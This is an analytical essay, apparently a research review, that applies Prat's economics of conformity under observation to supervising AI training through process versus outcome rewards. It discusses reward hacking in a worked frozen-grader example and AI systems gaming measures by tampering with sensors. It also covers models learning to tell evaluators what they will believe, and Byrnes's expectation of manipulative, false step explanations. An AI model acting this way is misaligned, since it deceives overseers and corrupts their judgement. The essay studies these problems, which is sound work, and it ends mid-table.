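In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) ran a field experiment with delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly, who question ministers in special sessions. The researchers arranged for an online newspaper to publish profiles of randomly chosen delegates, including what they did in these sessions, and compared these delegates with those who had no profile. On average, the profiles had no detectable effect on how delegates performed. In provinces where more people used the internet, however, delegates with profiles took less part in the sessions and had worse prospects of re-election.

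The overall comparison is a randomised experiment, and it shows no effect. The harm appears only when provinces with different levels of internet access are compared, and internet access was not randomised. Provinces with more internet users also tend to be richer and more urban, and their delegates may differ in other ways that affect how they respond to publicity.

If the harm is real, it fits a concern about loyalty better than a concern about ability. The Communist Party controls who can stand for election, so a delegate who embarrasses a minister in front of a large audience risks his seat. This is closer to Maskin and Tirole's pandering, except that the delegate panders to the party instead of the voters. He could have reason to do so even if both he and the party know exactly how competent he is.

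### Investment funds

In *The Structure and Performance of the Money Management Industry*, Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992) found that managers who invested in shares for US pension funds trailed the S&P 500 by about 1.3 percentage points a year in the 1980s. Prat contrasted them with mutual fund managers, who did better. A company with a pension plan can follow its managers' trades closely, while mutual fund investors mostly see returns, so conformity among pension fund managers could explain the difference.

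But pension and mutual funds differ in many other ways, including who chooses the manager. Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny's own explanation is that the company staff who hire pension managers prefer those who can explain poor results well, because the staff have to justify their choice to their bosses. That preference would reward a good account of the process over good performance, but it doesn't require managers to ignore what they know.

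A 2004 change in US regulation allows a better test. The Securities and Exchange Commission made mutual funds disclose their holdings every quarter instead of every six months, which some already did voluntarily. Parida and Teo (2018), in *The Impact of More Frequent Portfolio Disclosure on Mutual Fund Performance*, found that before the change, successful funds that reported twice a year earned almost 0.2 percentage points a month more than successful funds that reported quarterly. Afterwards they lost this advantage. Because funds had chosen how often to report before 2004, the two groups may have differed in other ways, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gap closed when the rule changed.

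The most likely reason for the losses is that other investors used the disclosures to copy the funds or trade ahead of them. Agarwal, Mullally, Tang and Yang (2015) found in *Mandatory Portfolio Disclosure, Stock Liquidity, and Mutual Fund Performance* that better-informed funds lost the most, especially if they held shares with little public information. These funds had the most to lose from being copied. Managers who conformed would also do worse, but we can't conclude from the losses that any managers conformed.

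*Mutual Fund Transparency and Corporate Myopia* (Agarwal, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2018) came closer to Prat's concern. After the rule changed, the affected funds traded with shorter horizons, and companies they held large stakes in became less innovative. A manager who must disclose his holdings every quarter may avoid a company whose research will take years to pay off, because investors could think he has chosen badly. But copying by other investors could have the same effect, by making it less profitable to hold such shares for years.

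Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts stayed closer to the consensus forecast than experienced ones did. This fits Prat's idea that reputation encourages conformity, but it can't show that visibility matters, because what clients could see didn't change. Inexperienced analysts may also have stayed closer to the consensus because they had less information of their own.

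### Behind a curtain in a Chinese factory

In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Bernstein studied assembly lines at a very large mobile phone factory in China, where managers could see the workers across an open floor. Students who took jobs on the lines reported that workers had developed faster methods but hid them by switching to the official method when managers were nearby. Workers did this because explaining a better method to a manager could be more trouble than it was worth.

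Bernstein then had curtains put up around a handful of randomly chosen lines and left the others open. Output on the curtained lines rose by roughly 10 to 15 per cent, and the improvement lasted for months. But with so few lines, chance differences between them matter more than in a larger experiment. The curtains may also have reduced distractions or made workers feel more like a team.

Managers still knew how much each line produced, so the experiment nearly matched the comparison in Prat's model, hiding actions while leaving outcomes visible. It also measured performance directly. But the workers had little reason to care whether managers thought them talented. They wanted to avoid trouble for breaking the rules, and the curtain let them try things and show one another what worked.

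### Conformity, lost privacy and lost experiments

At the Fed, in Vietnam and in the factory, people already knew what their superiors wanted, whether that was the chairman's proposal, the party line or the official way to assemble a phone. Transparency made people who departed from it easier to notice. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers found that in this situation, accountability for the process made people follow a guideline even when it was wrong.

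The Fed comes closest to Prat's account, because its members have private judgements and newcomers have reputations to build. The evidence there shows that some members became less willing to disagree, but it can't establish that they suppressed views that were right. In Vietnam, fear of the party explains the result more simply. The fund studies mostly show that rivals who can see a manager's trades can take some of his profit, even if he acts on everything he knows.

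At the factory, a worker who doesn't dare try a new method never finds out whether it works, and neither does anyone else. Prat's model leaves out this loss because the agent in it gets his signal without effort.

These problems call for different remedies. Delayed disclosure can protect a fund's trades from copying. The Fed's experience suggests that delay does less to prevent conformity, because members changed how they spoke even though the transcripts would not be public for five years. Workers who need to experiment need a place to do so unobserved, and their managers can still judge them by the line's output.

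## How far the economic model applies to AI training

The managers of the Chinese phone factory could leave workers unobserved because they could still count the phones. Many tasks people want AI systems to do have results that can't be measured like this, or can't be measured in time. The best-known argument for training AI systems by evaluating their steps starts from this difficulty.

### The case for supervising process

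Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the argument in Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) and credit most of the paper's new ideas to the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. They first argue that developers can train AI to outperform people at tasks where results are plentiful, such as keeping people watching videos or persuading them in a short conversation. For forecasts over several decades, government policy or research on AI safety, results are difficult or impossible to collect. If developers can train only on results, AI may help people persuade each other more than it helps them find out what is true. Developers could train systems for long tasks too if they split each task into short steps that a person can judge.

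Their second point is about safety. Any measure of results is a stand-in for what people want, and it doesn't fully separate what is good from what only seems good. A sufficiently capable system may find it easier to raise the measure by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the job. If developers don't reward results, the system has no measure of results to game.

Stuhlmüller and Byun expected strong pressure to train all the parts of a system together on one overall score, because this almost always improves the score, even though the parts lose their separate meanings. In vision and language research, systems trained as a whole replaced earlier structured ones.

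### What approval in advance prevents

A step is the result of whatever the system did before it. A proposed email, for example, may come out of five hours of computation that nobody can read. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA* (2023), Byrnes therefore asks where the safety is supposed to come from. He examines a version he learned from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. The system thinks in a closed environment, without access to the internet or people, and then proposes a step. For a small fraction of proposals, an auditor judges the step without carrying it out. The system is trained on her judgement, which applies only to what it did since its previous step. This is approval in advance, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues developed into a training method in *MONA* (2025).

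Suppose a system trained on business results happens to gain improper influence over a supplier, and profits rise. Training on results would strengthen that behaviour, and many rounds of it could produce a system that seeks power skilfully and covertly. Approving actions in advance prevents this because no reward depends on what happens after the action. Byrnes accepts that it solves this problem.

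Process-based supervision leaves other problems unsolved. A system may learn a goal that matches the auditor's approval during training but leads to different behaviour later. The method also trains the system to propose steps that look better to the auditor than they are. Byrnes expects the explanations attached to the steps to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and finally false where the auditor can't check them. He considers this much less dangerous than a system that manipulates people into helping it escape. But a system that proposes steps that look better than they are resembles Prat's manager, who buys technology shares when his own research favours blue chips.

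### What the supervisor's approval costs

If a supervisor must understand every step, an able worker can do only what the supervisor can follow. Firms accept this limit on many of their most capable employees because they would otherwise lose control of what those employees do. Byrnes thinks far more would be lost with AI, perhaps so much that the system could achieve nothing important. Even an employee who doesn't care about a project expects to see his supervisor again next week, whereas approval in advance trains a system as if only the supervisor's verdict on the current step mattered.

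In one of Byrnes's examples, a system designing an aircraft proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature its factory uses to temper steel. Even if the question is excellent, the auditor can train the system to ask it only if she can pick it out from perhaps a million similar proposals that don't help, which would require much of what the system has learned during the project. In another example, the system reports that it is unsure about a laser safety rule and proposes to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether it is really unsure, so she can reward only requests that look to her as if they would settle a doubt.

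The Go program AlphaGo played effective moves that expert players said their teachers would have scolded them for. If an auditor had scored each move in training by how strong players usually play, AlphaGo would have learned to avoid those moves. The same loss occurs in Prat's model, where the agent gives up useful information because acting on it would look wrong.

Byrnes's estimate of how much capability would be lost under process-based supervision depends on his assumptions about how future systems will work. He acknowledged that the systems of 2023, which were not very good at working things out or learning from their mistakes, might lose no capability or even gain some.

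### When nobody can see the result

Ought recommends supervising steps especially where results are unavailable. According to Prat's Proposition 4, when a principal watches an agent's actions, the agent is most likely to conform in these cases. "Conformism is deterred only by the fear of failure," Prat writes, and an agent has no reason to fear failure if nobody will see the result.

Prat illustrates his rule against revealing an action before its consequences with Sweden's freedom-of-information law, the oldest in the world, which gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until officials have implemented it. With approval in advance, by contrast, the supervisor sees an AI's proposed action before the AI carries it out.

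However, not watching is worse for a developer than for an investor. If Prat's investor sees neither trades nor returns, her manager still has his research and no reason to ignore it. A developer who scores neither steps nor results has nothing to train the model on, and is left with whatever it already does, for instance because it learned to imitate human writing. If the model is bad at the task, and the steps that people expect from an able system are usually right, even a conformist model would be an improvement. Prat's economic model leaves out this benefit because its agent is competent from the start.

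### Whether seeing the evidence helps

A defender of process supervision could reply that Prat's investor sees only the trade, while a supervisor who reads a model's reasoning sees the reasons for each step. If the manager could show the investor the financial accounts he had read, he would no longer have a private signal to suppress.

This reply works when the supervisor can check the grounds. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a case in which she can't. A chief executive with no technical training supervises an AI coding agent that proposes to restructure the login software. The agent then finds a hidden fault that occurs only when two operations overlap. Restructuring would expose the fault and cause login failures at busy times. The executive can't inspect the code and would see only the resulting failures and complaints. An explanation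 of the fault would look much the same to her whether or not the fault existed.

A signal can stay private even when both sides have the same data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its laser-scanner readings to a human operator. The drone's software can estimate the shapes of nearby objects from these readings, but the operator sees only a meaningless cloud of points.

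An extension of Prat's example, which is not in his paper, shows how good the supervisor's checks have to be. Suppose the investor never sees returns but asks for evidence from any manager who buys technology shares. A manager whose signal favours blue chips would have to fabricate that evidence to buy technology shares. If he succeeds, she puts the probability that he is able at 3/5, compared with 1/3 if he honestly buys blue chips. If she gives him a score of 0 when she catches him, he stays honest only if she catches at least four fabrications in nine. If she instead gives him the same 1/3 as an honest manager, he gains by fabricating unless she catches every case. Asking for evidence therefore removes the incentive to conform only if she checks it often and scores a fabrication below an honest but unimpressive answer.

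The committee experiment in Zurich is consistent with this. Observers read the whole discussion, including the members' stated reasons, but couldn't verify those reasons when they were given. The committees they observed made at least as many errors as committees that deliberated in secret.

### Matching the model to training

The parts of Prat's model correspond to parts of AI training, though some fit better than others:

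| In Prat's model | In AI training | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Private signal | Something the model has found or computed that the grader can't assess | The developer may be able to recover it by studying the model's internal workings |
| Action | A step that the grader scores, such as reporting a fault in code | The step may come with evidence |
| Consequence | The final result, such as whether the program works | A computer can often check it at once |
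| Belief that the agent is able | The grader's score | The score may measure correctness instead |
| The agent's payoff | The reward | The developer chooses the rule |

Economists have begun to build such models. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), an AI system observes a signal about the world and chooses an action, while its human designer is unsure how capable or biased it is. The designer chooses the rules in advance, as the employer does in Holmström's 1979 model but the investor in Prat's model does not.

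A fund manager conforms because he wants investors to think well of him, but a language model can learn to conform without any such desire. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so training will favour conforming if it scores better than using private information. In one respect, the theory fits training better than it fits people. Prat assumes that the manager cares only about the investor's opinion. That simplifies any real manager's motives, but a developer can make a grader's opinion a model's entire reward.

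### A worked example with a frozen grader

The following illustrative calculation applies Prat's numbers to a training run. It does not come from his paper or from an experiment.

Suppose a strong model and a weak model review the same number of programs, half of which contain a subtle fault. The strong model's signal is always correct when a program is faulty but is only a guess when the program is sound. The weak model's signal is always a guess. Both models report what their signals indicate. A developer trains a grader on these reports to estimate the probability that a report came from the strong model. She then stops updating the grader and uses its scores to reward a third model. On each program, this third model is equally likely to receive the strong model's signal or the weak model's.

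If the grader sees both the report and whether the program was faulty, its scores equal the investor's beliefs in Prat's example. It gives 2/3 for a correctly reported fault, 1/2 for a false alarm, 0 for a missed fault and 1/2 for a correct all-clear. A model that follows its signal earns, on average,

3/8 × 2/3 + 2/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 0 + 2/8 × 1/2 = 1/2

and a model that reports a fault every time earns

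1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 7/12

If the grader sees only whether the report was right, it gives 3/5 for success and 1/3 for failure. If it sees only the report, it gives 3/5 for any reported fault and 1/3 for any all-clear. The choice that training favours depends on what the grader sees:

| What the grader sees | Reward for following the signal | Reward for always reporting a fault | Accuracy of the better-paid behaviour |
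|---|---|---|---|
| Report and outcome | 1/2 | 7/12 | 1/2 |
| Outcome only | 1/2 | 7/15 | 5/8 |
| Report only | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/2 |

The incentive to conform is largest when the grader never sees the outcome, as Proposition 4 would suggest.

In Prat's model, managers gain nothing on average by conforming, because investors expect it and adjust their beliefs, but the frozen grader doesn't adjust. When it is given both the report and the outcome, the average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.58 while accuracy falls from 62.5 to 50 per cent. A developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well. The result is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measured reward without doing what it was meant to measure.

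Refitting the grader removes the false gain but doesn't restore accuracy. Once every report claims a fault, the reports no longer show which model wrote them, so the grader gives them all 1/2. It also has no new reports of sound programs to learn from. If it keeps its old scores for such reports, a model whose signal indicates a sound program has an expected score of 1/3 if it reports that and 1/2 if it reports a fault, so it has no incentive to return to honest reporting.

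A frozen grader that is given both the report and the outcome assigns scores equal to the beliefs of an investor who expects honesty. Prat's condition (4) determines whether honesty is the best response to those beliefs, so the grader encourages conformity exactly when the condition fails.

Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about models trained to answer questions. They call an answer honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. Suppose an evaluator rewards the answers she believes, and her mistakes during training follow a pattern the model can learn. Any model that earns the most reward possible in every situation will then give the answers she would believe instead of honest ones. Even if she makes no mistakes during training, the model may later do the same on questions she would get wrong.

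The first theorem assumes a perfect optimiser, and the second shows only that good feedback doesn't guarantee honesty. The cause of failure is also different. The theorems' evaluator is wrong about the answer, whereas the frozen grader's estimates of who probably wrote each report are accurate at first, and the developer's mistake is to use them as a reward.

### Checking a step and approving its appearance

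The problem disappears if the grader checks each report against the program and gives 1 for a correct report and 0 for a wrong one. A model that follows its signal then earns 5/8 on average, while one that always reports a fault earns 1/2. This is still called "process supervision", but it no longer rewards the model for looking able. Each step now has its own outcome, so the risk of failure that Prat relies on applies at every step.

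Whether process supervision encourages conformity therefore depends on what a step's score measures. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes two common meanings: the probability that the step is correct, and the probability that the attempt will reach a right answer. Math-Shepherd, a method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), estimates the second. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the score is 0.75.

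These scores depend on results, so nobody has to judge how a step looks. But a correct step can still get a low score if the model writing the continuations can't build on it. An unusual idea could be underrated for this reason, much as a conventional teacher might mark down AlphaGo's moves.

Other graders score a step by whether it follows good practice. *FaithMed* (2026) trains medical models with a judge that applies written criteria for asking a question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it and assessing the answer. It rewards a step for meeting the criteria better than other steps in similar circumstances. The judge can check some of this, such as whether the reasoning agrees with the evidence the model retrieved. But such criteria also describe how a careful doctor usually proceeds, so a model with a good reason to proceed differently may score worse.

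Graders meant to check correctness can end up rewarding steps that only look correct. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that process reward models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps. This is partly because even a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first serious error, so the grader learns from far more good steps than bad ones. *CoLD* (2025) finds that these models also give longer steps higher scores, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Bista warns that a model rewarded for plausible steps may come to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

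A checker doesn't have to be perfect. In the code-review illustration, suppose that it accepts a share f of false alarms because they sound expert, but never accepts a wrong all-clear. A model whose signal indicates a sound program earns 2/3 by reporting this and

1/3 + 2/3 × f

by reporting a fault. Honesty pays at least as well as long as f is no more than 1/2. If the checker accepts wrong all-clears equally often, honesty pays better for any f below 1. The errors that do the damage are those that favour one kind of answer, just as in Prat's model watching does harm only when ability shows more in one state than in the other.

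A developer can also make a score for appearance depend on the result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes Posterior GRPO, a method for writing code that rewards the quality of the reasoning only when the final program is correct. In the illustration, this is enough even if the quality score comes from the grader that sees only the report. A model whose signal indicates a sound program has a higher expected score for reporting this (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9) than for reporting a fault (1/3 × 3/5 = 1/5). If the developer instead took a weighted average of the quality score and a score for correctness, correctness would need at least 4/9 of the weight. Both remedies require a result to check, and the tasks that most concern Ought lack one.

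### Other differences between managers and models

A developer can keep a model's reasoning from the grader and still read it herself. Prat's investor has only one decision from which to judge ability, but a developer can copy a model and test it on thousands of problems with known answers, so she has less need to judge its ability from its reasoning.

But those tests may not resemble the work the model will do. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, note that performance on standard tests may be only weakly related to performance in real jobs. Copying also has a disadvantage, because any conformity that training produces will be present in every copy, whereas an investor with several managers may find that some of them resist conformity.

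Rewards can also come from a choice between two answers instead of an estimate of ability. In *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, Hörner and Onuchic (2026) model a judge who chooses between an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing. The truth is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each speaker wants only to be chosen. The judge has a rough idea of the truth, so if only one answer fits that idea, she knows who the expert is. If both fit, she has no reason to prefer either.

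The quack's behaviour depends on what she does in that case. If she tosses a coin, he does best by giving moderate answers, which are more likely to fit her idea. If she favours the more extreme answer by the right amount, he gains nothing by giving moderate answers, and the expert does best by telling the truth. When her idea is accurate to within 0.5, she picks the expert about 79 per cent of the time.

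Hörner and Onuchic apply their model to people who compare the answers of two chatbots, one of which has the information it needs. They show that rewarding a chatbot for seeming informed doesn't necessarily make an informed one conform. This result depends on the judge breaking ties in a particular way, which human raters may not do. It also assumes that exactly one chatbot is informed and that both know which one, but in training the two answers often come from the same AI model.

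Reputation may matter more literally to AI agents once people can hire them. Zhang and colleagues describe a labour market in which clients pay an agent according to the ability they infer from its record. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) examines the possibility that whoever controls an agent in such a market could abandon its identity and create a new one. Reputation then restrains the agent only if its good name is worth more than it could gain by cheating a client and starting again. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) adds that monitoring and incentives may work poorly for agents that act very fast, in great numbers and for reasons that people can't interpret. These problems concern trust in agents already at work, and a developer can't solve them by choosing a better grader during training.

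### Predictions that experiments could test

An experimenter could give a model information that the grader lacks, train copies of it with graders that see different things, and measure how often each copy acts on the information. If Prat's mechanism operates in training, then:

- Copies trained on approval of their steps alone should use their information least, and including results in the score should help. With the numbers in Prat's example, a grader that always sees the result should cause conformity once it sees the report in more than two-sevenths of attempts.
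- The loss should appear only where one choice is much better evidence of ability than the other. If strong and weak models each perform equally well on both kinds of case, seeing the step should do no harm.
- With a frozen grader, the reward should rise while accuracy falls. Refitting the grader to the new behaviour should lower the reward again without restoring accuracy.
- Graders that check steps against the truth should cause little conformity unless their errors favour one kind of answer.
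- Models that can tell when their information is reliable should conform less, since Prat found that managers who know something about their own ability have a weaker incentive to conform, though his main results still hold.

The essential comparison is with the copy rewarded only for results. If it ignored its private information as often as the others did, the cause would have to be something other than how the copies were rewarded, perhaps habits the model learned from human writing before this training.

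## Training experiments on mathematics and reasoning

None of the experiments in this section makes that comparison. The model and its grader see the same problem, so the model has no private information beyond what it works out for itself. The experiments can still show what happens when researchers reward steps instead of answers. Mathematics suits this purpose because people can usually check the answer against a key, and they can also check the steps.

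### How researchers build and use step graders

To build a step grader, also called a process reward model, researchers collect solutions, label each step and train a language model to predict the labels. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative if it was wrong or unreasonable, and they stopped at the first negative step. The researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current grader rated highly, because these revealed the grader's mistakes.

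The labellers knew the right answer but did not see a reference solution. Seeing one might have biased them towards one path. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) did show their annotators a reference solution, and asked them to identify the first step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution.

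Human labels are expensive, so many researchers use a model's continuations to label steps, as Math-Shepherd does. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that human labels have the advantage of not tying the grader to one model. In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much the labels depend on the model by having two models label the same 1,000 solutions. The models agreed on only 79 per cent of the steps, and less often on longer solutions.

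Once trained, the grader gives each step t a probability q_t of being correct. Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to score a whole solution.

Researchers can use the score to pick the best of many attempts, which leaves the model unchanged, or as a training reward. Only the training reward can teach the model to conform. Bista describes a reward of log q_t for each step. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of the q_t values, which avoids the problem with adding up plain step scores. But the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so any extra step with a probability below 1 lowers the total reward, even if the step checks the model's work.

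### The first comparisons

Uesato and colleagues compared several ways of training a model on primary-school word problems. Some models learned to imitate human solutions, which supervised their reasoning steps, while others learned only from attempts that had reached the right answer. The researchers also trained an answer grader, which predicts whether an attempt will reach the right answer. They counted wrong answers and had people check the reasoning behind right answers for mistakes.

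| Training | How the final solution was picked from 96 attempts | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers only | Answer grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Answer grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Answer grader's scores | Answer grader | 13.8% | 5.5% |
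| Imitation, then answer grader's scores | Answer grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then step grader's scores | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Supervising steps had little effect on the answers but a large effect on the reasoning. One model trained only to get the right answer was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. It correctly multiplied six by two, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day".

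The figures for reasoning are imprecise because they come from 200 problems per model and the people checking often disagreed. The 19.8 per cent in the first row would be 7.9 per cent if both checkers had to find a mistake, and 31.7 per cent if one was enough.

The answer grader improved the reasoning almost as much as the step grader did, although its training data did not mark which steps were wrong. Its predictions matched human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the grader than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

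The last row comes closest to testing the effect of training on step scores. At each step the researchers generated 96 candidates and kept the one the grader scored highest, then trained the model on the resulting solutions. Wrong answers fell slightly, from 14.1 to 12.9 per cent. Although the grader stayed fixed, accuracy did not fall as it does in the frozen-grader illustration. But training lasted at most five rounds, so the model had little opportunity to exploit the grader.

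Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their step grader picked a correct answer for 78.2 per cent of the test problems. It beat both an answer grader and a majority vote, and its lead grew as it had more attempts to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for the answer grader and 61.3 per cent for the majority vote.

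The two graders had been trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a second comparison with smaller graders, all trained on the same solutions. They used the large step grader in place of human labellers. The graders trained on step labels still did best. Among the answer graders, those trained on the large grader's overall judgement did better than those trained on the answer key, because under the key a solution counts as correct even if it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

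Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better. However, they never used the grader's scores to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their experiment shows that a step grader is good at choosing among solutions, but not that a model should learn from it.

### Why DeepSeek went back to answers

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek described training a model, R1-Zero, without any step grader. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. A simple program checked the answers, or ran the code against tests, and gave a further reward for following the required layout. The training method then compared each attempt's reward, r, with the rest of its group:

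advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four of the 16 attempts are correct and all 16 have the same layout, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. Training then makes everything in the correct attempts more likely, including any bad steps. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are incorrect, the model learns nothing from the group.

R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 competition for secondary-school pupils rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its reasoning grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, often after writing "wait". DeepSeek had given it no human demonstrations at this stage, suspecting that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

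DeepSeek had tried step graders and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, checking whether a step is correct is difficult, since automatic labels may be poor and human labeling doesn't scale. Third, a model trained against a learned grader finds ways to exploit it, and retraining the grader takes computing power and complicates the process. DeepSeek still considered step graders useful for ranking finished answers, and it presented its experience as a setback, not proof that they can't work in training.

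None of these reasons is conformity as Prat describes it, but one of DeepSeek's measurements comes closer. R1-Zero mixed languages in its reasoning, so for the later model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The reward made the reasoning easier to read, as people preferred, but slightly lowered performance.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) also describes attempts to reward steps using another model's judgement, rules that check intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. None worked for any of the three model sizes on either of the two datasets. A reward that looked plausible for linear algebra differed substantially from one that looked plausible for logical inference.

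### Step graders since then

Researchers have since found ways to train step graders with less labelling. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* rewards a grader only for the verdict its written reasoning reaches. Training on 3,200 solutions labelled right or wrong raised a small model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first faulty step. A published grader trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels scored 56.5, though it started from a different model.

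The paper also gives a lower bound on how much the grader's reasoning must reveal about the steps. In bits of information, it is at least

(doubt about the verdict before reasoning) − (doubt due to wrong verdicts) − (doubt that would remain if every step's label were known)

Suppose right and wrong solutions are equally common and look alike at first, so the first term is 1 bit. If 10 per cent of the verdicts are wrong, the second term is 0.47 bits. If the steps fully determine the result, the third term is 0 bits, and the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If the steps only loosely determine the result, the third term grows and this guaranteed minimum can fall to zero. This fits Uesato and colleagues' suspicion that their answer grader learned to check steps because the task was mathematics.

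A better grader can still be exploited when a model trains against it. *VeriGate* (2026) cites earlier work in which models raised their step scores by exploiting quirks of the grader, without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any learned step grader brings back a weakness that checking answers by program removes. It proposes checking steps by program too, wherever the type of each operation determines what a valid result looks like.

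*Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) similarly rewards individual steps in logic puzzles. A symbolic solver checks the model's deductions, and the model gains up to 0.40 for novel ones and 0.30 for consistency with the solution, and loses up to 0.15 for contradictions. The final answer is worth 0.60. The solver accepts a valid deduction whether or not a person would have tried it next, so this kind of step reward should create little pressure to conform to human reasoning.

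In 2026, developers mostly reward answers or test results, and researchers who add step scores often limit their influence. *VeriGate*, as its subtitle indicates, makes step-level supervision depend on a verifier. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) gives step scores more weight as the model gets better at a problem. Its rule for correct solutions gives them no weight if every attempt fails. In failed attempts, it penalises only the thoughts that led directly to the wrong answer, to avoid suppressing useful ideas that the model hasn't fully explored. Bista warns that combined rewards are hard to calibrate and can conflict.

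### Whether answers carry enough information

The usual theoretical argument for step labels is that a single score at the end says too little about a long attempt. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this disadvantage is limited under certain conditions. They assume that the total reward is the sum of unknown step rewards. A developer who sees only totals can then search for the rule for scoring steps that best reproduces them. If she has n attempts of H steps and K candidate rules, one of which is true, her error in valuing a new way of behaving is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

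H^(3/2) · √(C · log(K/δ) / n)

C measures how well the data cover the new behaviour. It is the largest ratio, across all positions and steps, between how often the new behaviour takes a step from a position and how often that step from that position appears in the data. Learning from totals therefore needs more data than learning from step labels, but only by a factor that grows as a power of H.

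Suppose that an attempt consists of 20 choices between two options, and that the data come from choosing at random. A model that always makes the same series of choices takes each step twice as often as it occurs in the data, so C is 2. The model produces the whole series about a million times as often. Earlier analyses suggested that learning from totals would depend on the ratio for the whole series, but Jia and colleagues show that the ratio for each step is enough.

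This works only if different routes lead to the same positions. In written reasoning, the position is normally everything the model has written so far, so every route leads to a different position and C is itself about a million. Emadi says long reasoning does not meet the theorem's conditions, because C grows exponentially with length.

Emadi's own result concerns how fast information about an early step fades before it reaches the outcome. Let η be the share that survives each later step, Δ² the strength of the signal to begin with and n the number of attempts. In simplified form, results reveal whether a step was good only if it lies within

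ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

steps of the end. With η at 0.85, Δ² at 0.2 and 10,000 attempts, this critical horizon is about 47 steps. Doubling the number of attempts adds only about four steps, and a horizon of 100 would take some 57 million. Repeated attempts at the same problem help less than they seem to, because their results are correlated. If the correlation is 0.25, even an unlimited number of attempts is worth no more than four independent ones.

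When a chain is longer than the horizon, somebody has to inspect intermediate steps. If information fades at a constant rate, the inspections should be evenly spaced. In a 100-step chain with a horizon of 47, one inspection halfway would leave stretches of 50 steps, so the developer needs two inspections. If the rate varies, each inspection should come as late as the remaining information allows, so inspections are closer together where information fades faster.

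If the outcome of an attempt provides little information about an early step, that step also made little difference to the model's chance of success, at least given how the model currently continues. This helps explain how DeepSeek succeeded with very long attempts and no inspections. A developer who wants right answers can often do without information about each step, but the lack of it is a more serious problem for a developer who needs every step to be valid.

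### When step rewards change the best behaviour

Step rewards can also lead a model away from the best result. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give the exact condition for avoiding this. At every point in an attempt, each action that maximises the total step reward must also be one that maximises the expected final result. In symbols, with h for everything that has happened so far,

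A_step(h) ⊆ A_result(h) for every h

A grader that favours what an able solver would usually do violates this condition whenever the model has found a reason to do something else. Wu and colleagues single out scores based only on the latest piece of evidence, since earlier evidence may have changed which action is best. The condition describes the best possible behaviour under each reward, so we can't use it to predict how closely training will approach that behaviour.

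Jia and colleagues show that a common way of scoring steps can lead to the wrong behaviour. Suppose that a developer scores each step by the chance that a reference model would succeed after it, and adds up the scores. Suppose also that the reference model succeeds 80 per cent of the time from the start. A familiar first step gives it a 90 per cent chance of success, whatever the second step is. An unusual first step guarantees success if the right second step follows, but the reference model finds that second step only half the time.

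| First step | Chance after it | Chance after the best second step | Sum of the chances | Sum of the increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
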